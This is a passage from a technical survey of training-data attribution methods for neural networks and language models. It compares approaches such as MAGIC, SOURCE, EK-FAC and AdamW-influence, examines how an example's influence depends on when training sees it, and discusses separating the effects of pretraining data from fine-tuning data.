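Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the linear approximation, but their measurements also include the error from substituting gradients for the Hessian. The convolutional network's scores may also contain error from using only a random subset of its parameters. The linear approximation should become nearly exact as the learning rate approaches zero, yet the convolutional network's correlation fell from 0.791 at $10^{-5}$ to 0.767 at $10^{-6}$, while the perceptron's rose from 0.786 to 0.948.

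### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of how far off each predicted displacement is. For parameter $i$, the error that update $t$ adds is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert d_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i}}}+\frac{(H_t d_t)_i^2}{v_{t+1,i}}\right).$$

The left-hand term reflects changes in the loss's curvature as the parameters move, and the right-hand term reflects Adam's use of squared gradients. Both grow with the square of the displacement, so doubling an example's effect on the parameters roughly quadruples the error. The estimate sums these terms over the remaining updates and needs one extra Hessian-vector product per update and no retraining.

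To test it, Deng and colleagues retrained the perceptron and the convolutional network without each of 4,992 uses of training examples, at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. The rank correlation between estimated and actual errors ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across the four cases.

This could help a developer decide which scores to distrust, but it doesn't correct them. It gives the size of the error in the parameters and not its direction, so a large error may hardly affect a particular query. Some of the correlation may also arise because examples with large effects tend to have large errors. The tested version also assumes that later updates neither amplify nor shrink earlier errors. That may be reasonable for 78 updates on MNIST, but it would fail in a run like the one in which Lee and colleagues saw gradients grow until they overflowed.

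## Choosing a method for the number of predictions and the budget

Methods that follow a training run need extra storage during training and extra computation afterwards, in very different proportions.

| Method | What to save during training | Work per training run | Work per query | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Optimizer states at intervals, batch order, all randomness | None | Three to five times the training computation | Interactions between removed examples |
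| SOURCE | About six checkpoints, learning rates, Adam's step scaling | A curvature estimate for each segment | Products with each segment's curvature and with the training gradients | The step at which an example appeared, and any growth of small changes |
| Per-use embeddings | A compressed gradient for every use, plus Adam's running averages for the AdamW version | One backward pass over the stored gradients | One gradient and a dot product per use | Detail removed by compression, and the exact Hessian |
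| Final-model scores (EK-FAC, TrackStar, TRAK) | The final parameters | One or two passes over the training data | One gradient and a dot product per example | Timing, data order and the optimizer's history |

### When exact metagradients become too expensive

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom needed about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU to compute MAGIC's scores for one query. Each additional query takes the same amount of time, so 100 queries take about 25 hours and 1,000 take more than ten days.

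The compute needed for final-model scores hardly depends on the number of queries. For each model it averages over, TRAK computes one gradient per training example and one per query. With 50,000 training images, going from one query to 100 adds only 0.2% to the number of gradients. Ilyas and Engstrom put TRAK and EK-FAC at 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single query, which would be 5 to 25 hours. On those figures, TRAK and EK-FAC start to take less total time than MAGIC at between 20 and 100 queries.

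Faster software greatly reduces the number of queries needed for EK-FAC to be faster than MAGIC. In the GPT-2 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, MAGIC took about 20 seconds per query, while EK-FAC scored all 64 queries in 171 seconds with the Bergson library and 17 seconds with dattri-LLM. EK-FAC was therefore faster from about nine queries with Bergson and from the first query with dattri-LLM. Timing both methods on a small sample would help in choosing between them.

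A score that takes less compute may also be much worse. The older methods predicted retraining on CIFAR-10 far less accurately than MAGIC did, so a developer with 100 queries and 25 hours to spare should still prefer MAGIC. A developer can also try two other ways to reduce compute before giving up exactness. If they only need to explain average performance on a set of examples, they can treat the average as one query. Quirke and colleagues also suggest training and attributing a LoRA adapter instead of the full model.

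### Cheap scores from recorded gradients

Liu and colleagues also tested AdamW-influence, the per-use method that accounts for Adam's running averages. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the true effects of dropping single uses, and the time to score all 64 queries. Some versions use a fixed number of parameters per layer and average the scores from ten random subsets of that size.

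| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.85, 19 minutes | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 per layer | 0.76, 28 seconds | 0.64, 103 seconds | 0.63, 170 seconds |
| AdamW-influence, 512 per layer | 0.68, 10 seconds | 0.53, 51 seconds | 0.44, 73 seconds |
| EK-FAC in dattri-LLM, uncompressed | 0.66, 17 seconds | 0.43, 7 minutes | 0.40, 57 minutes |
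| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 seconds | 0.33, 5 minutes | 0.37, 6 minutes |

On GPT-2, MAGIC scored 0.83 in 21 minutes. AdamW-influence with 8,192 parameters per layer came fairly close in less than half a minute, and on the two larger models it was the most accurate of the methods that finished. The version of AdamW-influence that uses all parameters is slow because it carries each query's gradient back through the run separately, so its running time grows with the number of queries, as MAGIC's does.

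These conditions favour AdamW-influence, whose accuracy falls as the number of updates or the peak learning rate increases. The runs had only 16 updates and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The benchmark also shares three authors with the paper that introduced AdamW-influence, though that matters less than the short runs. The times exclude training.

Recording Adam's averages adds little to the storage. Deng and colleagues count $b+1$ gradient-sized vectors per update for the SGD formula with a batch of $b$ examples, and $b+3$ for the AdamW formula, which is about 6% more for batches of 32.

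Recorded gradients can also reduce the computation needed for final-model methods. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that preparing these methods often takes longer than the fine-tuning run being explained, because they recompute gradients that training already computed and discarded. Traceprop instead saves compressed copies of the gradients during training. Each saved gradient was computed with the parameters at that point in training, so it differs from the gradient at the final model.

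### Covering many queries with a few backward passes

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues found a way to approximate MAGIC's scores for many queries without a backward pass for each. Let $Y$ be the matrix of scores, with queries as rows and training examples as columns. Let the columns of $V$ be the queries' gradients at the final parameters, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the data weights. By the chain rule,

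$$Y=V^{\top}J.$$

MAGIC normally starts its backward pass from one column of $V$ and returns one row of $Y$. It can also start from a weighted sum of the columns, $Vz$. Because the backward pass is linear in its starting vector, it then returns the same weighted sum of the rows, $u=z^{\top}Y$.

To get back to individual queries, the algorithm estimates each row by its projection onto the measured sums, which is the closest vector that they can form. With a single measurement $u$, the estimate for query $q$ is

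$$\hat Y_q=\frac{Y_q\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u.$$

The dot product $Y_q\cdot u$ can be computed without knowing the row $Y_q$, because it equals $v_q^{\top}(Ju^{\top})$, where $v_q$ is the query's gradient. The vector $Ju^{\top}$ describes how the final parameters move when all the data weights change together in the direction $u$. One forward-mode pass through training computes this vector, and its dot product with each query's gradient gives $Y_q\cdot u$ for that query.

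If two queries have rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, measuring their sum gives $u=(4,2)$, with $u\cdot u=20$. The forward pass gives each row's dot product with $u$, 14 and 6, so the estimates are $0.7u=(2.8,\,1.4)$ and $0.3u=(1.2,\,0.6)$. One pass in each direction approximates both rows, and measuring a second, different combination would recover them exactly. The saving depends on the rows being similar. If 500 queries had completely unrelated rows, 50 measurements could capture only a small part of them.

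### Why MAGE and SPELL measure different combinations

Chen and colleagues give two rules for choosing the weights $z$. MAGE is meant to minimize the total squared error in reconstructing the matrix, while SPELL is meant to maximize the average LDS. These goals conflict when some rows of the matrix are much larger than others.

Suppose three queries have rows $(100,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and there is time for one measurement. Measuring the first row leaves an error of 1.4% of the matrix's size, but gives no information about the other two queries. Measuring the second row leaves an error of almost 100%, but gives the right scores for two of the three queries. The second choice has the higher LDS, because LDS counts every query equally regardless of the size of its row.

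The best combinations for either goal depend on $Y$, which is unknown, so both rules rely on the query gradients. MAGE first measures the combination with the largest total gradient, then the one with the largest gradient in the remaining directions, and so on. These combinations are the leading eigenvectors of $V^{\top}V$, in order. SPELL scales each query by the estimated length of its row so that large rows don't dominate. It has no estimates at the start, so it follows MAGE for at least the first ten measurements. It also sets a minimum for the estimated length, because a row whose length is badly underestimated could otherwise dominate the next measurement.

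Real query sets can be more uneven than the example. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the row lengths spanned more than eight orders of magnitude, and a quarter of the queries accounted for 99% of the sum of squares. For 600 queries on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the top quarter accounted for 77%.

The next table covers 500 queries in each setting. The first number in each cell is the error relative to the size of the whole matrix (lower is better), and the second is the LDS at 1% deletion.

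| Method | ResNet-9, 50 passes | ResNet-9, 100 passes | TinyStories model (92M), 50 passes | TinyStories model (92M), 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49, 0.24 | 0.16, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.53, 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.84, 0.34 | 0.78, 0.45 | 0.82, 0.39 | 0.73, 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.62, 0.25 | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.82, 0.32 | 0.67, 0.45 |
| One query per pass | 0.92, 0.22 | 0.85, 0.34 | 0.95, 0.27 | 0.88, 0.41 |

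MAGIC with all 500 passes had an LDS of 0.91 for ResNet-9 and 0.995 for the TinyStories model. SPELL therefore reached a little over a third of MAGIC's score with 50 passes and about half with 100. A better rule for choosing combinations would not help much. When Chen and colleagues chose them using the full matrix, which would be unavailable in practice, the LDS for ResNet-9 rose only to 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.52 with 100.

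At 15 minutes per backward pass, 500 queries would take 125 hours with MAGIC and 12.5 hours with 50 measurements. The 12.5 hours exclude the 50 forward passes, which Chen and colleagues do not count in the budget. If only 50 of the 500 predictions matter, running MAGIC on those 50 is better because it gives exact scores.

A low reconstruction error can also hide poor results for some queries. With 500 passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE's relative error was below 0.5%, but its LDS for the quarter of queries with the smallest rows was 0.35, compared with 0.59 for SPELL and 0.88 for exact scores. For the quarter with the largest rows, MAGE scored 0.92 and SPELL 0.76. A developer can check for this imbalance in advance, because ranking queries by gradient size gave almost the same order as ranking them by row size in both settings.

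### What current software supports

Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. For MAGIC, it trains the model with its own deterministic trainer. To retrain without an example, it sets the example's loss weight to zero and leaves the batches unchanged, as a fixed-seed test requires. It can also record gradients during training with the Hugging Face trainer, though this slows training by an estimated 17%. The documentation lists support for several GPUs or machines and a setting for loading a saved optimizer state.

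The dattri-LLM library includes data value embeddings, AdamW-influence and several final-model methods. It records per-example gradients from an existing training program without changes to the training loop. Liu and colleagues used it with the unmodified trainer for the OLMo models, which Bergson's MAGIC and SOURCE cannot run under. The library stores each gradient with a fingerprint of the example's content and the step at which training used the example, so gradients can still be matched to their examples when the data is shuffled.

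Liu and colleagues ran final-model methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four H200 GPUs. Their largest test of a method that follows training used a model with 7 billion parameters and 16 updates.

### What a training run must log

A developer who might want to attribute a run later should save:

- the seed, and the state of the random-number generator at each checkpoint;
- the identity of every example in every batch, in order;
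- the learning rate at each update, and the settings for weight decay and gradient clipping;
- checkpoints that contain the full optimizer state as well as the parameters;
- the software versions, number format and settings that make GPU operations repeatable.

Apart from the checkpoints, the log takes little space. Eight-byte identifiers for 10,000 batches of 512 examples come to 41 megabytes. Before starting a long backward pass, it is worth checking that a rerun from the log matches the original run. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, MAGIC's rerun matched the original validation loss to within $10^{-5}$.

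Per-use embeddings also require the gradients themselves, and the developer has to decide before training starts how to compress them. The AdamW formula doesn't work on randomly projected gradients, so a developer who may want to use it should instead save a fixed random subset of each gradient's entries, along with Adam's averages for the same parameters.

Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen released only the final parameters, but outsiders can still log their own fine-tuning runs and apply attribution to them.

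### A decision procedure

1. Check what the run saved. If only the final parameters exist, use EK-FAC or TrackStar, and don't use the scores to decide when an example mattered.
2. Decide whether the target is one model or the average over seeds. For the average, start with SOURCE, which already averages over data orders.
3. For one model, combine queries wherever an average would answer the question.
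4. Run MAGIC on one query and compare its predictions with a few dozen retrainings on the same seed. If they disagree, MAGE and SPELL will fail too, because they approximate the same scores. Try a smoother training recipe or a shorter attribution window.
5. If the predictions hold up, multiply the number of queries by three to five training runs. Use MAGIC for every query if that is affordable. If there is time for only about a fifth as many passes, use SPELL to predict the effects of removing data, or MAGE to find the examples behind the largest effects.
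6. If there are too many queries even for that, if nobody knows them yet, or if MAGIC doesn't fit in memory, use per-use embeddings with the formula for the run's actual optimizer. Check them by dropping a few dozen single uses and repeating the run.

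## How an example's influence depends on when it was seen

The same example can matter more at one point in a run than at another because later updates overwrite its effect, the learning rate changes, and its gradient depends on what the model has already learned. In the three-update example, target 4 had 3.5 times as much effect when it came last as when it came first. Overwriting alone would have made the ratio 4, but by the last update the model was closer to the target, so the gradient was an eighth smaller than at the first update.

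The learning rate scales an example's own update and also determines how strongly later updates overwrite it. Suppose the single-number model trains on two data points. With a learning rate of 0.5 for both, the final parameter contains 0.25 of the first point and 0.5 of the second. If the rate falls to 0.1 for the second point, the parameter contains 0.45 of the first and 0.1 of the second, so the ranking reverses. Dividing each share by the learning rate of its own update gives 0.9 and 1, which hides the reversal. Most large training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, so it matters whether a study has divided by it.

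### Three phases in a pretraining run

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and used data value embeddings to estimate how much each batch affected the final model's loss on held-out text. They divided the scores by the learning rate. Average influence was very high for roughly the first 2,000 updates, while the loss was falling fast. Influence then dropped and stayed low through the early and middle part of the run, before rising gradually until the end. They found the same three phases when they trained GPT-2 from scratch, both on 1% of the Pile and on WikiText-103 for three epochs.

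Overwriting and a change in gradient size are enough to produce this shape. Suppose that gradients have size 10 at the very start and size 1 from then on, and that every 1,000 updates erase 5% of whatever effect remains from earlier examples. After 50,000 updates, an example from the start has an effect of 0.77, compared with 0.13 for one from update 10,000, 0.36 for one from update 30,000, and 1 for one from the last update. The first example's effect shrinks the most, but it started so large that it is still larger than the effects of those in the middle. Wang and colleagues saw this when they tracked the same examples across checkpoints.

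An example can also lose influence because the model learns the same thing from later examples, so the low phase doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot what it learned in the middle of the run.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for three epochs and used a copy of a training passage about a military video game as the query. We would expect the original passage to have the most influence on the loss for its copy, and it did after the second and third epochs. After the first epoch, however, a passage about the history of war scored higher. They attribute this to the timing of the video-game passage, which was first used in the low phase.

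I am less sure how high the first phase should be. The embeddings assume SGD, but these runs used AdamW and gradient clipping, which both limited how far a large gradient could move the parameters. The scores may therefore overstate the effect of the large early gradients. The learning rate also rose from near zero over the first 2,000 updates, so dividing by it raises the earliest scores further.

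The late rise is not universal either. It was absent when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, but appeared when they trained the same model on WikiText-103 for three epochs. They attribute the rise to overfitting on a small dataset.

A separate experiment that doesn't rely on the scores also supports the view that timing matters. While training Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many candidate examples as each batch needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched the gradient on validation text. Selecting this way only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 2,000 updates, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of that improvement.

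The claimed savings are hard to reconcile with these figures. If 2,000 updates are less than 4% of the run, the run had more than 50,000 updates, and more than 60% of them came after update 20,000. Yet the paper reports that the two selected stretches make up less than half of training and that the saving in computation is more than fivefold. The early result is therefore more informative, since it shows a large gain from a stretch that is short whichever figures are right.

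### Why influence might change sign

Overwriting and the learning rate change the size of an example's effect. A change in what the model has learned can also turn a helpful example into a harmful one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied this with the Bayesian influence function. It uses a cloud of models close to a checkpoint, which they generate by taking small noisy training steps while pulling the parameters back toward the checkpoint. The influence of example $z_i$ on a query $f$ is

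$$\text{BIF}(z_i,f)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell(z_i,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big),$$

where the covariance is over the models in the cloud. Suppose the query is the loss on another example. If nearby models that do better on $z_i$ also tend to do better on the other example, the score is negative, and giving $z_i$ more weight should help.

This measures how sensitive the model is to an example at one checkpoint, even if training has not used the example yet. Unlike an unrolled score, it does not account for what happens to the effect afterwards.

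The prediction of sign changes comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It describes Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. With $n$ examples, the theory gives each region of parameter space an approximate cost of

$$nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the region's lowest average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest cost. Take a simple region with $L=0.5$ and $\lambda=5$, and a complex one with $L=0.4$ and $\lambda=20$. The simple region costs less up to about 1,040 examples, and the complex one costs less after that. Learning can therefore proceed in stages, with a fairly abrupt transition between them.

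Near a transition, the cloud contains models from both regions. If a share $\pi$ comes from the new region, the covariance between the losses on two examples is the average covariance within the regions plus

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_i\,\delta_j,$$

where $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the changes in average loss on the two examples between the regions. This term is largest when $\pi$ is one half. If the new region lowers both losses, it makes each example more helpful to the other. If it lowers one and raises the other, it makes them more harmful. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, and it can end up with a different sign because the covariance within the new region may differ from that in the old one.

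The theory shows only that peaks and sign changes in influence are possible. Lee, Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and SGD is still missing, so the prediction needs testing on real training runs.

### A network that learns animals before dogs

The first test used eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine, each with a list of features. The network had two layers and no nonlinear functions. Networks of this kind learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and this one first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

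The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, because dogs and sparrows are both animals. It became harmful when the network began to separate mammals from birds. The peaks in influence came when the network's internal representations of the objects split apart.

Retraining without the dog changed the losses on the other objects in a similar pattern over time. The researchers displayed the sampling settings that best matched the retraining, which weakens this evidence. But a mathematical derivation for this network gave the same pattern, as did damped classical influence scores computed at successive checkpoints, so the sign changes are not a product of the Bayesian measure.

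In a more direct test, they removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points. Removing it around epoch 3,000 raised the loss on the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 lowered it the most. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. Every update used all the remaining objects, and the learning rate was small and constant, so neither the order of the data nor a changing learning rate can explain the difference. The researchers added up the changes in loss during those 100 epochs only, so overwriting by later training can't explain it either. The cause must be what the network had learned by then. Because the measurement stopped after the 100 epochs, the test doesn't measure how much of the effect lasted to the end of training.

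### Timing the practice of one skill

In language models, Lee, Smith and colleagues mainly studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", a model with this ability predicts "B". In Pythia-14M, the influence of tokens in such patterns on each other began to grow after about 128 updates, peaked at around 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became harmful.

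These are correlations across checkpoints, but the researchers also ran an intervention that provides causal evidence. They trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 updates and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 during one window of 500 updates. They repeated this with windows at different points in the run, keeping the starting parameters and data order the same.

Without extra weight, the parts of the network that perform induction formed at around update 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented them from forming properly. In the window starting at update 2,000, it had little effect on when they formed. In the windows starting at 4,000 and 5,000, it made them form earlier, in one case at about update 5,000. The Bayesian influence function, measured on the ordinary run, predicted this order, with induction tokens interfering with each other early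 on and helping each other later.

This experiment is the best evidence here that the stage of learning matters in a language model, because it tests the effect of changing the data at a chosen time. It covers one small model, one skill and one starting point. It also measures how soon the skill appears, so it doesn't show whether the final models would differ much after longer training.

Lee, Smith and colleagues warn that unrolled scores may hide how an example's influence changes between stages of training. An example that helps early and harms later could get a total score near zero. This is a fair objection to summing an example's scores over a whole run, but data value embeddings can score each use of the example separately, so a developer can inspect those scores before summing them.

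### From worked examples to primitive facts

The arithmetic experiments by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also compare four attribution windows from the same 152M run. Each window started from a later checkpoint, when the model could solve more of the 200 test problems. The three middle columns give the families' ratios among the most helpful 5% of blocks, where a ratio of 1 again means chance level. The last column gives the typical change in test loss from removing a random 1% of blocks, relative to the loss at that point.

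| Problems solved at the start | Worked examples | Primitive facts | Web text | Relative effect of removing 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.13 | 0.22 | 0.08% |
| 17 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.22% |
| 89 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 0.21 | 1.14% |
| 174 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.11% |

Worked examples were the most overrepresented family before the model could solve any problems. By the time it solved 89, primitive facts had overtaken them. Each of the four windows had 100 updates, with the same batch size and constant learning rate, so the model's progress is the most likely reason for the shift. These scores also predicted the results of retraining well, which nobody has shown for the other language-model scores in this section.

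The shift does not confirm the sign changes that Lee, Smith and colleagues predicted, because the ratios among the most harmful 5% of blocks changed in nearly the same way. All four windows also came from a single parent run.

Whether training data matter less later in training depends on whether their effect is measured in absolute terms or relative to the loss. The absolute effect of removing 1% of blocks fell by a factor of 44 between the first window and the last, but the loss fell by a factor of about 600, so the relative effect grew.

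The effect of timing can also be confused with the effect of novelty. On fully trained 86M models, web text became more common among the most helpful blocks and worked examples became less common. The model had already seen every arithmetic block in those windows, while the web blocks were new, so Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues attribute the change to the freshness of the data.

### Progress toward the final parameters in Pythia

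The widest survey, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 pretraining runs, each with 154 public checkpoints. The runs come from the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the PolyPythias, which repeat some of the smaller Pythia runs with different starting parameters and data orders.

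Their measure has no query. It is the amount by which an update reduces the squared distance to the run's final parameters $\theta_T$. For an update that moves the parameters by $\Delta_t$, this is

$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2=2\,\Delta_t^{\top}(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2 .$$

They divide it among the examples in a batch as if the optimizer were SGD and use the nearest earlier checkpoint in place of the exact parameters. In a check on the 70M model, the approximate and exact scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

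In the 1.4B model, the average contribution was largest at around update 40,000 of 143,000. For most of the first 70,000 updates, fewer than about 1% of examples moved the parameters away from their final values, but 8 to 10% did near the end. Computing and science texts made up much of the lowest-scoring 5% in the first half of training. Later they became less common there and more common in the top 5%, while literature became more common in the bottom 5%.

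The peak at update 40,000 and the low middle phase that Wang and colleagues found can't confirm or refute each other, because the two measures can differ even when the data stays the same. Suppose the single-number model starts at 0 and trains three times on the value 10 with a learning rate of 0.5, reaching 5, 7.5 and 8.75. By the measure of Nishida and colleagues, the first update contributes 62.5 and the last about 1.6. Yet skipping any one of the three updates changes the final parameter by exactly $-1.25$. The first update moves the parameter furthest, but if it is skipped, the later updates make up most of the difference.

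At a given model size, Nishida and colleagues found similar shifts between kinds of text across different starting parameters and data orders, except in a 410M run whose training had failed. The shifts varied somewhat more when the data order changed, but they were consistent enough that they probably don't come from which texts the model happened to see early or late. The model's stage of learning is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not vary the learning-rate schedule separately, and text difficulty also differs between subjects.

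The runs agreed less well across model sizes. Science and computing texts became less common among the lowest scores later in training in models with 410M parameters or more, but more common toward the end in the 70M and 160M models. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same stages more slowly, which would fit these results but has not been tested. The top 5% showed no trend common to all six sizes.

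The choice of endpoint also affects the scores. Replacing the final checkpoint with the one at update 140,000 barely changed the rankings, but using update 30,000 gave a correlation of $-0.55$ with the original scores. Some of that reversal is unavoidable, because four of the five tested intervals came after update 30,000, when further progress often moved the model away from that checkpoint.

The shift toward science texts may not reflect what a model needs to perform well. When Nishida and colleagues instead compared each example's gradient with the gradient of the loss on a particular subject, the results varied by subject and did not consistently show the shift. For example, when the target was the loss on other science texts, science texts already dominated the top scores early in training. The Pythia results are therefore weak evidence for saving science texts until late in pretraining.

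### The same data in a different order

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) directly tests whether order alone can change the outcome of training, which none of these scores does. The task is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of those possible. The networks had the same starting parameters, training data and learning-rate schedule.

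The network reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen pairs after 659 epochs with one random order repeated in every epoch, and after 487 epochs with an order sorted to give the numbers a regular pattern. With a new random order in each epoch, accuracy on unseen pairs was only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, although the network had memorized the training data.

The task is unusually well suited to producing such a striking contrast. Networks can solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves around a circle. Almost any fixed order of the pairs contains some periodic pattern, which can reinforce such waves when training repeats the order hundreds of times. LeDoux notes that a fixed order might not help in tasks without this structure.

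Data scarcity also matters. With the much smaller modulus of 97 and 26.5% of all pairs, networks learned the task with either fixed or reshuffled orders, and learned only about 20% faster with fixed orders in a test with one seed. On the harder task, the fixed random order succeeded with all six seeds and the sorted order with five, but LeDoux ran the reshuffled order with only one seed.

Repeating an order also keeps the same examples together in each batch, while reshuffling regroups them. The experiment shows that the arrangement of identical data can determine whether a network learns a task, but it can't separate the effect of batch order from the effect of which examples share a batch. A language model trained in a single pass over its data never repeats an arrangement, so the effect LeDoux found could not build up in the same way.

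## Separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning data

Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained language model on its customer-service records, and the resulting model gives bad legal advice. The cause may be the records, the web text from pretraining, or both. The company can easily edit the records, but it may need a different base model if the pretraining data are the cause.

Staff can check the role of fine-tuning without an attribution method by asking the base model the same questions, since that is the model the company would have had without fine-tuning. If it gives the same advice, fine-tuning wasn't needed to produce the problem. If it doesn't, pretraining may still have made the model prone to learn bad advice from the records. Tracing the advice to particular pretraining documents is harder, because it means predicting what would happen if someone removed a document and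 then repeated pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Why pooling the two datasets fails

To score a pretraining example with the classical influence function, we have to pool the pretraining and fine-tuning data and treat the fine-tuned parameters as the minimum of the combined loss.

The single-number model shows how badly this can go. Suppose we pretrain on 90 numbers that average 0, which takes $\theta$ to 0. We then fine-tune on 10 numbers that average 10 and stop when $\theta$ reaches 9. Fine-tuning has covered nine tenths of the distance to 10, so a tenth of any change in the pretrained value remains in the final $\theta$.

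One of the pretraining numbers is 4. Without it, pretraining would have ended at about $-0.045$, so the final value would be 0.0045 lower. The pooled formula instead divides the gradient at the final value, $9-4=5$, by the 100 examples and predicts an increase of 0.05, which has the wrong sign and is 11 times too large. The gradient is large because fine-tuning moved the model away from all the pretraining data, which is unrelated to how this example affected pretraining.

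Sometimes the pooled formula can't be computed. Developers may replace a model's output layer when they fine-tune it, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. A language model gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary, but a classifier made from it may have only two outputs, so the pretraining loss is undefined on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions usually keeps the output layer, so the formula can be computed, but the error in the example above remains.

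### One minimum after another

In *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) replace the pooled minimum with a separate minimum for each stage. They divide the network into shared weights $W$, which pass from pretraining to fine-tuning, and output layers specific to each stage. Removing a pretraining example changes the shared weights by $\Delta W$, which the classical formula estimates from the pretraining loss alone. The next step depends on whether fine-tuning updates $W$.

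If the shared weights are frozen, fine-tuning fits only the new output layers $\Theta$. The change $\Delta W$ then affects a query directly, because the prediction passes through $W$, and also indirectly, because the output layers settle at a different minimum. With $F$ as the average fine-tuning loss and subscripts for its second derivatives, the total effect is

$$\Delta f\approx\big(\nabla_W f-F_{W\Theta}F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}\nabla_\Theta f\big)^{\top}\Delta W.$$

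The two effects can cancel. Suppose the prediction is $W\Theta$ and the fine-tuning target is 6. With $W=2$, fine-tuning gives $\Theta=3$. If a change in the pretraining data raises $W$ to 2.1, fine-tuning gives $\Theta\approx2.86$ and the prediction is still 6. A pretraining example can therefore change the shared weights without changing predictions on queries that resemble the fine-tuning data.

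If fine-tuning updates $W$ as well, the pretrained weights are only a starting point. When the fine-tuning loss has a single minimum, the fully converged model does not depend on pretraining. A neural network's loss has many minima, and training tends to end at one near the start, so Chen and colleagues add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that grows with the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The pretraining data then influence the final model by determining where this penalty is centered.

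Chen and colleagues tested both versions on small convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, they pretrained the networks to distinguish birds from frogs and fine-tuned them on the other eight classes. On MNIST, they pretrained on the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned on 4 to 9. They then removed individual pretraining images, repeated both training stages, and compared the change in test loss with the score.

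| Setting | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shared weights frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST, shared weights frozen | 0.47 |
| MNIST, frozen, inverse Hessians left out | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, shared weights updated | 0.40 |

The scores clearly contain information about pretraining, and the curvature matters. But a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variance, and fine-tuning a language model usually updates all the weights. Some of the unexplained variance may be retraining noise, since removing one image has so little effect.

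The scores helped little in cleaning the pretraining data. Removing the 10% of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy on the fine-tuning task from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. Of the 8,000 test images, the model classified about 17 more correctly after the first removal and about 6 fewer after the second.

Chen and colleagues also looked at when pretraining data matter most. The average size of the scores was 0.055 when the fine-tuning task was again birds against frogs, and 0.025 when it was automobiles against deer. In a different setup, tripling both the fine-tuning examples and the number of updates reduced the average size from 0.22 to 0.15. Chen and colleagues did not check these estimates by retraining, but it makes sense that pretraining matters more for similar tasks and less after longer fine-tuning.

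### Multi-stage scores for language models

Bao and colleagues adapted the version with updated weights to language models. Their score for a pretraining example $z$ is

$$\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(G_{\text{ft}}+\lambda_{\text{ft}}I)^{-1}\,(G_{\text{pt}}+\lambda_{\text{pt}}I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters, and $G_{\text{pt}}$ and $G_{\text{ft}}$ are the Gauss-Newton matrices of the two stages. EK-FAC approximates both matrices. The example's gradient comes from the pretrained model and the query's gradient from the fine-tuned one, so a new output layer causes no trouble. The penalty for distance becomes part of the damping $\lambda_{\text{ft}}$. The calculation needs only the two finished models and their data, so outsiders can apply it to public models without any intermediate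 checkpoints.

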